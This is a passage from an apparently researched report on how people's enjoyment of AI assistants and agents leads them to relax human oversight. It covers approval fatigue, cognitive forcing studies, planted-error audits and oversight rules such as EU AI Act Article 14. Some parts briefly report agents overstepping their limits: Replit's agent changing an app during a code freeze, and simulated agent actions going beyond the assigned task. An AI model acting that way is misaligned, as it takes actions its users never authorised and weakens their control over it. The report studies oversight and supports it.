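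How much AI text people kept reflects the authority they gave the AI more closely than their expected use does. Many submitted proposals in which over 75% of the sentences came from the AI. They may have read every sentence first, so this alone doesn't show over-reliance. Researchers could use Dell'Acqua and colleagues' data to compare each person's mood with the share of AI text they kept, ideally with experts marking which of the kept sentences were wrong.

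### Taking on more work

A one-day workshop is too short for habits to form, but Ranganathan and Ye's *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) covers eight months at a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed work there two days a week and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day. They often did so without being asked, according to an extract in disassociated's *Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026).

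Some of this was delegation. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Ranganathan and Ye describe employees running several agents at once and reviving long-postponed jobs because AI could "handle them" in the background. They attribute this partly to employees' feeling that they had a "partner" to help them through their work.

The feeling of having a partner fits the idea that people hand over more to a tool they like, but it isn't the same as having fun. The study also found cognitive fatigue and unsustainable hours alongside a surge in productivity, and Willison says he finds the extra productivity exhausting. People can evidently keep delegating while their work becomes less pleasant.

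Running agents in parallel probably also reduces how closely people watch them. An employee with one agent can follow it for a whole hour, while an employee with four has an average of 15 minutes for each. The second employee supervises each agent less because they have started more jobs, without having decided to trust the agents more.

### Employees' attitudes, confidence and anxiety

Employees can feel uneasy about a tool they find useful, and the standard acceptance questionnaires have no scale for that unease. In *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*, Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm and added three scales to the original 2003 UTAUT model. The new scales measure attitude (overall feeling about using AI, including whether it is enjoyable), self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to work with it) and anxiety (apprehension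 about it).

Just over half of the employees (1,256) used AI at work. The share was 70% among directors and 50% among consultants, but how often users used it hardly differed by seniority. Anxiety differed by seniority and years of experience, though each accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Wolfe and colleagues didn't test which groups were the most anxious.

Only people who already used AI answered the questions about attitude, confidence and anxiety, so the results leave out anyone too anxious to start using it. The student surveys similarly left out people put off by AI's mistakes. Belief in AI's usefulness correlated at 0.64 with attitude but at only 0.30 with intention to use it. The intention scale was less consistent than researchers normally accept, which may have lowered the second correlation.

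*Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) treats AI as a colleague, which sounds closer to delegation. It proposes that people have a worse attitude to AI if they are anxious about dealing with it, feel uneasy about its human-like traits, or believe humans are unique. But it links attitude to how often people say they use AI, not to what they let it decide.

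Wolfe and colleagues' measures of use don't cover this either. They asked only whether people used AI, how often, and how long they had been using it. Researchers could also ask which decisions each person lets AI make without review. That would help them compare people who are confident because they know how to catch errors with people who are confident because they have never noticed one.

### Pressure from managers

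Employees may also use AI because their managers want them to. Several users at the Department for Work and Pensions said they had applied for a licence mainly because of a manager. At the Department for Business and Trade, people were less likely to use Copilot if their line manager or colleagues were hesitant about it. Both findings come from remarks in small sets of interviews. Wolfe and colleagues note that in the original acceptance model, other people's expectations matter most when an employer requires people to use the technology.

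Targets and rankings could increase use even if nobody likes the tool, but their effect on authority depends on what managers count. In the cross-government trial, an "active user" was someone who had used Copilot at least once in 30 days. A reluctant employee could meet a target based on that definition by asking for one summary a month and ignoring it. If managers instead ranked staff by the number of cases they closed with AI, time spent checking would lower an employee's position. Such a ranking raises c, the burden of a check, in the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile when p × L > c. People might then give an agent more authority even if they dislike it and know exactly how often it fails.

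Microsoft's dashboard gave the Department for Business and Trade no data on individuals, so rankings based on it can't explain Copilot use there. Managers could still have formed an impression of who was using Copilot by talking to staff.

Fear of falling behind is harder to observe. Some users at the Department for Work and Pensions worried that people would lose their jobs because of AI. Wolfe and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of US workers were worried about the future of AI at work and 36% were hopeful. Worry could make people practise with AI to stay employable, or it could make them avoid helping to build their own replacement. Being busy doesn't always push people towards AI, since some Copilot users said they had too little time to work out how to use it.

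Pressure better explains why people start using a tool than why they want to keep it. Half of the users at the Department for Work and Pensions recalled being extremely interested in Copilot when they first heard of it, but 77% were extremely interested in keeping it. They answered both questions in the same survey, so they may have misremembered their initial interest. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 30% of the licences went to randomly chosen staff, who were as satisfied as the volunteers. But only about 54 of those chosen at random returned usable diaries, and staff who ignored Copilot had little reason to keep a diary.

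The Procter & Gamble experiment gives the firmest evidence that pressure alone doesn't explain why people feel better when they use AI at work. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and everyone had a chance to impress senior managers, with separate prizes for each group. Extra pressure on AI users is therefore unlikely to explain their better mood. But the experiment can't show why people use AI in offices where they are under pressure to use it. An employer could find out by introducing a usage target in some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others, then comparing enjoyment, errors and the permissions people give their agents.

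### From a good score to wider permissions

High satisfaction scores could widen an agent's authority through a series of ordinary decisions, none of which requires anyone to judge whether the software is reliable enough to act alone. For example, staff like an assistant that drafts letters, so their employer renews the licences and buys more. The supplier then adds agents to the same product, and administrators switch them on because the product is already popular.

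The weakness in this reasoning is that the score also reflects the work of the people who correct the drafts. Suppose an assistant makes a serious mistake in 10% of letters and staff catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. If they send 5,000 letters, 50 go out wrong. The staff honestly rate the assistant 8 out of 10, because its drafts are quick to fix. If their employer then lets an agent send the same number of letters without review, 500 go out wrong, even though the software is no worse than before.

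Copilot's users did this kind of checking. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions said "I'd be gutted if I lost Copilot", but never used its text as the final document. This person's enthusiasm would raise a satisfaction score, but they were not asking for Copilot to have more authority, so their enthusiasm should not be counted as support for unattended agents.

The cross-government report describes an early step in the sequence. Microsoft introduced agents partway through the trial, too late for the Government Digital Service to evaluate them, but the report records "strong positive feedback" and says that many departments were eager to explore them further. Participants who tried agents also struggled to identify which documents an answer came from, which makes an answer harder to check.

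HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, took part in that trial and has since moved towards agents. It bought 32,000 Copilot licences and required staff to complete 90 minutes of training before using one, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. ICAEW's *HMRC making slow progress in tackling agents’ pain points* says the licences were for drafting and summarising. In April 2026, HMRC's chief AI officer, James Mitton, said it was about to switch on agents in Copilot's chat tool. He wanted the whole organisation to have powerful tools that staff "can safely play with", Horton (2026) reports in *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*.

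This case documents a move from a popular assistant to agents, but it doesn't show that the assistant's popularity caused the move. In Horton's account, Mitton's reasons include less friction in daily work and more confidence and familiarity with AI. The account mentions neither satisfaction scores nor error rates. Familiarity can teach people where a tool fails, but it also forms habits. Showing that a score widened an agent's permissions would require a record of the decision that lists the score as a reason, along with the permissions before and after.

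HMRC has also kept some decisions for people. Wall (2026), in *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK*, a page published by Microsoft, says that a human with tax expertise will review and sign off any decision in a tax review case. HMRC is developing an agent that summarises complaints for the staff who handle them. A handler who reads only the summary keeps the formal authority to decide, but sees only the parts of the complaint that the agent included.

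## Checks that reduce over-reliance and that users dislike

HMRC could ask its complaint handlers to write down their own view of a complaint before they see the AI agent's summary. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and deliberate pauses are meant to stop doctors settling on the first diagnosis that fits.

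*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice. Its 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, from about ten options each time. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

In two plain designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with a short explanation. The three forcing designs made it harder to reach:

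- People chose for themselves, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

| Measure | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong pick | n/a | 64% | 48% |
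| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1–5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The forcing checks reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people who had these checks still did much worse than people who had no AI. The checks made no detectable difference to performance across all the questions, so some of the gain was apparently offset by worse answers when the AI was right.

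Buçinca and colleagues concluded that people liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance the least, but the averages only weakly support this. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and liking were not statistically significant, and the three forcing designs didn't differ from one another. The trade-off appears mainly in correlations. People who did well when the AI was wrong also tended to trust it less and want it less. Someone who notices the AI's mistake has good reason to trust it less, whatever the design, so some of the dislike may come from catching errors rather than from the extra effort.

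Unexpectedly, the clearest dislike came from the half of participants who scored higher on "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys thinking hard. They rated their wish to use the forcing designs at 3.44, compared with 3.75 for the plain ones, although forcing cut their over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Enjoying mental effort evidently doesn't make people enjoy having it imposed on them. The lower-scoring half liked both kinds of design about equally.

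### Weaker results with language models

Later experiments with language models found smaller and less consistent benefits. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so even the comparison group had one of the 2021 forcing designs. Other groups also got a reminder to verify the advice, coloured highlights on words where the model's confidence was low, or advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it.

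| Logic questions where the person and the AI disagreed | Followed wrong advice | Followed correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 66% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 58% |

Highlighting and unstated answers made people more cautious in general, which protected them from bad advice but may also have led them to reject good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, and only on the logic questions. No design significantly raised the share of correct answers.

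Agents often present a plan before they act. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on such plans with 214 people. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a plan for a writing task, others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third group did both. According to the abstract, the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. It did better than the what-if prompt, but no prompt differed significantly from having no check. The assumptions group had the highest raw average accuracy, but the lowest accuracy after adjustment for the tasks and people's traits.

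Forcing has also failed in a professional setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

### What happens when ratings decide

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people found the advice less helpful with any of the three additions, including the reminder that improved their decisions on the logic questions. A company that tested all four versions and kept the one with the best ratings would keep the plain advice, even if nobody there wanted careless users. The gap in liking in the 2021 experiment was only 0.16 points, too small to be reliable among 199 people, but a company with millions of users could easily detect a gap of that size and act on it.

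Users' ratings are a poor guide to which checks to keep, as well as to which to drop. The people who answered both of Ghosh and colleagues' prompts gave them the highest helpfulness ratings, but the two prompts together didn't detectably reduce over-reliance.

Removing a check also doesn't always make users much less safe. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so the approval requests gave them little protection.

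### Which part of the calculation each design changes

The earlier rule, that checking pays when p × L > c, assumed that a check catches every error. If it catches only a share d of them, checking pays when

d × p × L > c

In the supplier example, the expected loss p × L was £10 per payment. Suppose that clicking through a familiar request costs 10p of the user's time and catches 5% of mistakes, saving 50p. Writing down the expected amount before seeing the agent's figure might cost £4 of the user's time and catch 80%, saving £8. If the interruption also spoils £8 worth of enjoyment, this check costs the user £12 to save £8, so the user will turn it off. An employer who pays for the user's time and bears the losses would still be £4 better off with the check on.

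| Design | Main change |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Raises d, because the person has something to compare the answer with, and raises c |
| Waiting | Raises c, and raises d only if people think while they wait |
| Asking for the answer | Adds a small cost to using the AI at all |
| Reminders and highlighted doubts | Raise the user's estimate of p |
| Showing what a command will do | Raises d and lowers c |
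| Undo and saved versions | Lower L |

The last two don't require more effort from users, so there is less reason to expect people to dislike them. Many current approval requests could be more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports of damaged files in which the request had shown a command but not its effect. For instance, running a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that products give users fuller information about plans and file edits than about commands, which usually appear as a single raw line. This may be one reason Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions.

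Wu and colleagues recommend saved versions and rollback for an agent's other actions as well as its code, so that people don't have to catch every problem in advance. A rollback restored Lemkin's database, but rollback can't unsend an email, so some actions still need a check beforehand.

### Fewer checks, placed where they matter

The usual objection to friction is that it wastes time and trains people to click without reading. Hospital staff who get too many needless warnings start to ignore them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites alert fatigue among physicians as a case where cognitive forcing may make people follow automated advice more. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fits the same pattern.

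The standard reply is selective friction, in which the software lets routine actions through and stops the user only for rare, high-stakes ones. In the earlier example, checking all 200 payments cost £600 and prevented £2,000 of expected losses. Suppose 20 of the payments go to new suppliers and account for £1,600 of those losses. Checking only these costs £60. The other 180 would cost £540 to check and carry only £400 of expected losses, so it is cheaper to leave them unchecked.

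Selective checking works only if the software can identify risky payments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. It missed 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. With the same miss rate, the selective policy would cost about £676 in checks and undetected losses, more than the £600 for checking everything. But checking everything would stay cheaper only if the user caught at least 96% of the mistakes over 200 payments, which seems unlikely for someone clicking through one routine request after another.

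*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) compared constant friction with friction applied only when users' trust was high, rather than before high-stakes actions. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, and after each one they rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

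When people's trust was above 8, showing them reasons the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance, provided they saw such reasons only at those moments. Showing reasons every time helped less, and when the AI was overconfident, highly trusting people who saw them every time did worse than those who never saw any. A ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance. In a small test with a real language model, over-reliance at high trust was 42% when reasons were shown only at those moments and 56% without them.

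These groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and everyone learned the right answer after every question, which users of agents rarely do. The software also needed people to report their trust. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the course of the interaction, they could not reliably tell when it was high.

Yan's main experiment, the simulated day of agent actions, gives less reason to expect that placing checks better would help. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the assigned task.

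| Who decided | Requests per person | Excessive actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user wrote rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | About 40% |

The language model asked users to approve ten actions, including all seven excessive ones. When users were asked about every action, seven of the 18 requests were excessive. Users who received only the model's selected requests saved about 20 seconds but blocked no more of the excessive actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so asking selectively could work better over a full working day.

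People who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, so they apparently wanted the final say. They then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, perhaps because they felt that their rules had already screened the requests. Yan added some of these people later, without random assignment, so comparisons with the other two groups are imperfect. Across all three groups, people approved about half of these requests, which is less than the summary by Salerno and colleagues suggests. Ratings of control did not differ reliably between the rule-writers and either other group, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the weaker protection.

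Some developers already build tools that ask for the user's approval only before certain actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computations. By default, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project freely, but must ask before writing elsewhere or submitting a computation. Users can also choose an autopilot mode with no confirmations, so the check protects only those willing to keep it on. The paper doesn't test whether people read requests more carefully when there are fewer of them.

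### Can checking be satisfying?

People generally prefer to avoid mental effort, according to a review of more than 100 studies described in *Accepting AIs Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM). But they may still value what the effort gives them. The closest test of this is *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), in which 24 people did short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six deliberately awkward ones. One of the awkward ones made people draft their own answer first, another replied only with questions, and a third showed its text only while the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard.

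All six made the work slower and more demanding, and made people feel more strongly that the result was their own. Feeling ownership isn't the same as enjoying the work, and people may have felt it just because they had written more of the text themselves. The tasks didn't test whether people caught the AI's mistakes. Chen and Gero found that friction helped people when they put the effort into writing and hindered them when they put it into managing the interface, which suggests that a check should at least make people think about the decision.

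Ghosh and colleagues' interviews give more direct evidence that people can like a check. Twelve people tried the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and no prompt, and ten wanted at least one prompt in their everyday tools. But they had used each one only briefly, so the novelty had no time to wear off, and they may have been polite because a researcher was on the call. Those who disliked the assumptions prompt mostly objected to it when the AI's reasoning was already clear, and one called it "more annoying than helpful". A check that appeared only when something was in doubt might have bothered them less.

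## Oversight rules: the EU's Article 14 and its alternatives

Users can turn off a check that annoys them, and companies can drop one that lowers their ratings, unless a rule obliges them to keep it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known such rule, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Singapore has issued guidance on AI agents, Microsoft has drafted a code for its own models, and the European Commission has proposed limits on addictive design. Nobody wrote these measures to stop people from giving a tool more authority because they enjoy using it, but each addresses part of that problem.

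### What an overseer must be able to do

High-risk systems include AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI safety components in certain products under Annex I, such as lifts. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in safeguards or specify them for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to put in place. Riskier and more autonomous systems need stronger measures.

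Article 14 lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The examples here involve a recruiter who oversees an AI that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults | The recruiter knows that nobody has tested it on nursing jobs |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much | She notices that she has agreed with the last 200 rankings |
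| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 isn't an 80% chance of success in the job |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output | She interviews someone it ranked last |
| Stop it safely | She halts the ranking without losing any applications |

Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database, also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

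Article 14's requirements do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley. An annotated copy of the Act, *Article 14: Human Oversight*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has already published a guideline on the article.

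### Over-trust is covered, pleasure is not

The clause on automation bias comes closest to addressing enjoyment. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine what it means for a law to name a psychological tendency, and point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable the overseer to stay aware of the bias. But the deployer usually decides how many cases she handles in an hour and whether anyone praises her for speed, and both affect how tiresome each check feels.

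Awareness is also a weak requirement. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual meets it, and a regulator would struggle to prove that an overseer had been unaware. The evidence in earlier sections is mixed on whether awareness helps. A reminder to verify improved people's use of advice on logic questions, but developers who had heard of security problems with agents more often approved actions without close review than those who hadn't.

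Of the four ways enjoyment can lead people to give a system authority, Article 14 best addresses the one in which they overrate the system because they like it. An overseer who properly understands the system's limits can weigh them against her good impression of it. The phrase "automatically relying" also comes close to describing habit, but people seldom notice a habit while acting on it.

Article 14 doesn't address the user who knows a tool's error rate but skips checking its output because checking interrupts work she enjoys. She has all five abilities the article lists and chooses not to use them. The article also doesn't specify which permissions an agent should start with or when they may be expanded, though a regulator could argue that letting an agent act unattended by default is out of proportion to the risk.

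On a bolder reading, Article 14 might also cover careless approval. Oversight must address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A provider whose records show users approving almost everything would have difficulty arguing that careless approval was unforeseeable. The provider might reply that clicking "approve" is the intended use, and no court has had the chance to decide.

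The larger limit is that Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Claude Code, Replit's agent and Copilot are not high-risk in the uses described so far: writing software, drafting and summarising. Any of them could become high-risk if an employer used it to screen job applicants. Even then, the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people. A summary can strongly influence a decision, as with HMRC's planned complaints agent, so the exemption may cover cases where oversight matters.

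### Singapore's limits come before deployment

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI covers agents directly. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it on 20 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, including those that use another company's agent. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

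The framework has four parts, according to Baker McKenzie (2026): assessing and limiting risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly. Computer Weekly adds that the framework addresses automation bias and unauthorised actions.

When an organisation limits an agent's risks before deploying it, staff have not yet formed a habit of using the agent or come to enjoy it, so neither habit nor enjoyment can influence the first limits. This is an advantage regardless of how well anyone assesses the risks. The pressure to relax the limits comes later, when staff know the agent and find its requests for approval tedious. Early limits therefore help only if changing them later takes more than a click.

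A firm that is legally accountable for its agents' mistakes has a reason to insist on checks, because an employee who skips one risks the firm's money. A private person who lets an assistant pay the household bills has no employer to insist on checks.

### Microsoft's draft binds the model, not the user

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, whose overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the company's AI would never resist correction or shutdown and would have to count any violation of the code as a failure. The code therefore ranks human control above task completion, since an agent that breaks the rules to finish a task has failed at it.

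*Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not yet using the draft code in training. The company asked for public comments over six weeks and intended to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models from 2027.

A model that followed such a code would have helped Jason Lemkin, whose agent changed his app during a code freeze. It would do less for someone who gladly switches on auto-approve. The agent doesn't violate the code by acting on that permission, and the user can still stop it whenever they look. The code also covers only Microsoft's in-house models, while the Copilot in the British trials ran on OpenAI models.

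Microsoft asked the public, among other things, how its AI should interact with someone in a sensitive state. A similar question about delegation is whether an agent should accept wider permissions from a user who has approved each of the last 300 requests within a second of seeing it. The agent could respond by asking for a narrower permission or by showing what the wider one would allow. This suggestion is an inference from the approval data and is not part of the reported draft.

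### Rules against compulsive use

Some rules target engagement itself. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that covers manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive features. This proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

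The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require services to let users disable features designed to encourage compulsive use, as well as features whose makers could reasonably foresee that effect (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

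An off switch helps people who already want to stop, but someone who is enjoying an agent has no reason to look for it. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes a similar but broader criticism, that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users.

The proposal's effect on delegation is less clear. Domínguez de Olazábal includes AI agents that act on people's behalf among the problems it tackles. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether it would protect consumers well in relation to agents. They note that it would treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. Widening an agent's permissions might count as one too,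 but the parts of the proposal they discuss don't settle that.

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) addresses addictive design only as a practice between businesses and consumers. It probably wouldn't cover an employee using a coding agent at work. Lemkin called Replit's agent addictive, but he might also fall outside the proposal because he was building a commercial product.

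California has a narrower rule for companion chatbots. SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing interaction, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Such a reminder suits a product whose risk grows with the hours a person spends talking to it. With an agent, however, a user can hand over more authority while paying less attention. If a user on auto-approve takes the break, the agent keeps working unsupervised.

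### What a rule on delegation would need

A rule to stop people from delegating more to an agent because they enjoy using it would have to apply when they widen its permissions. Five requirements would cover most of the ways enjoyment could influence that decision. Some have precedents, and the rest are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Requirement | Who has proposed or tried it |
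|---|---|
| Permissions widen only when logged error rates are low enough | SaaStr advises 30 days of full review before relying on an agent; a fixed error threshold is an inference |
| Satisfaction scores stay out of the decision | Inference from the Copilot evaluations |
| Planted errors test the reviewers | Anthropic's research vendor tried it once; airports do it routinely with baggage screeners |
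| Someone who doesn't use the tool signs off | Article 14 will require two people to confirm biometric matches; using an outsider for permissions is an inference |
| Agents start with narrow permissions | Claude Code did until August 2026 on most plans |

Feng and colleagues, whose scale of autonomy resembles the ladder of authority, have also proposed "autonomy certificates". An outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its capabilities and surroundings. The user's feelings would not affect this limit, but a user could still increase the agent's autonomy too quickly within it.

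**Logged errors.** An error threshold demands a lot of evidence. In the supplier example, the threshold below which checking wasn't worthwhile was 0.15% of payments. If a firm checks n payments and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly

3 / n

The firm needs 2,000 checked payments without a mistake to lower that limit to 0.15%. At 40 payments a day, that takes 50 working days and costs £6,000. A single mistake raises the number of payments needed to about 3,160. Many firms would find this slow, but a month of good impressions is much weaker evidence than it feels.

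The method is impractical for large losses. If a mistake could cost £200,000 instead of £2,000, the threshold falls to 0.0015%, and the firm would need 200,000 error-free payments, or about 20 years of them. It would do better to cap the amount the agent can pay or keep requiring approval for large sums. The firm should also keep a separate log for each kind of action, since a good record on invoices is poor evidence about refunds. When it switches to a new model, it should rebuild at least part of the record.

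**Planted errors.** A log contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed. If reviewers catch a share d of them, the upper limit becomes

3 / (d × n)

If reviewers catch one mistake in five and find none in 2,000 payments, the firm can conclude only that the error rate is below 0.75%, which is five times the threshold. To show that the rate is below the threshold, it would need 10,000 such payments.

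Without a measure of d, the rule could reward the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. Someone who likes the agent and no longer reads its requests will report no errors, so the log will look perfect and the agent will get wider permissions. Planted errors reveal when someone has stopped reading. Airport software, for example, inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. An office version would mix false invoices with real ones and block payment if someone approved them.

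Only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a planted dangerous command, so the correction could be large. The estimate of d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, is also rough. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. Planting errors more often would narrow that range, but it would also make reviewers more alert than usual, so they would seem better at catching errors than they normally are.

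An employer could still use satisfaction scores to choose software or improve an interface. They are a poor basis for deciding what an AI tool is allowed to do, since they partly reflect the corrections that staff make, although mood and quality did rise together at Procter & Gamble. A satisfaction score also adds little to a decent error log. If errors are hard to log, as with the tone of a letter, a better substitute is a scorer who doesn't know which letters the AI wrote. The Department for Business and Trade judged its observed tasks this way.

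One alternative is to require sign-off from someone who doesn't use the agent. They have no enjoyable session to protect and no habit of approving its requests. But they also don't experience the interruptions, so they may demand checks that aren't worth the effort. They would need to see how much work the checks take, along with the error log and the planted-error results, and have the power to refuse. A manager who has promised the board savings from AI would not be neutral, even if they have never used the agent.

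**Narrow starting permissions.** Cautious defaults prevent people from granting broad authority without noticing. The Digital Fairness Act would take the same approach to games, switching off in-game currencies for minors unless a parent approves. But Claude Code's cautious default produced a stream of requests that users almost always approved. A narrow default probably works better when it limits what the agent can reach, as Replit's separate databases do, than when it makes the agent ask for permission more often.

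Employers could follow all five requirements. For private users, the provider would have to carry out most of them, for instance by withholding an "always allow" button until the agent has a good record on that kind of action. The provider profits when people use the agent more, so someone else would have to audit the record.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that the whole approach has two flaws. First, people can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell which is which. Second, the policies therefore provide a false safeguard, which makes it acceptable for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the developer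 to the official overseeing the algorithm.

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of valid benefit claims, an error rate no agency would accept without human review. An agency adopts the system because it assumes a reviewer will catch nine in ten of the mistakes, leaving 1% of valid claims wrongly rejected. If she catches only two in ten, 8% are wrongly rejected. The reviewer has improved the results slightly, but the agency would not be using the system without her.

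Green would shift the burden of proof to institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Enjoyment strengthens the argument in one respect, because a pleasant system gives its overseer less reason to look for faults, and people can take her satisfaction as further proof that the arrangement works. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a similar warning that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

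Defenders of Article 14 can reply that, besides human oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy, data and risk management. The article describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain despite these requirements. If those other requirements work as intended, a provider could not legally sell a system with a known 10% error rate merely by adding a reviewer.

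People are also better at oversight in some cases than in others. The expert quiz players rarely followed misleading suggestions, and some of the checks in the previous section reduced over-reliance. These findings conflict with Green's proposal less than they seem to, because it would allow oversight backed by evidence. An agency could produce that evidence by planting errors, for example.

Green doesn't recommend removing people, so a third reply, that doing so could leave nobody able to stop a system or hear a complaint, counts only against a cruder version of his argument. A harder problem for him is that institutions can grow fond of tools too. Public reviewers might approve a popular assistant for the same reasons its users do, unless they saw error rates first. His evidence also concerns government algorithms, so applying it to personal agents requires further argument.

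### Would staff switch to unapproved tools?

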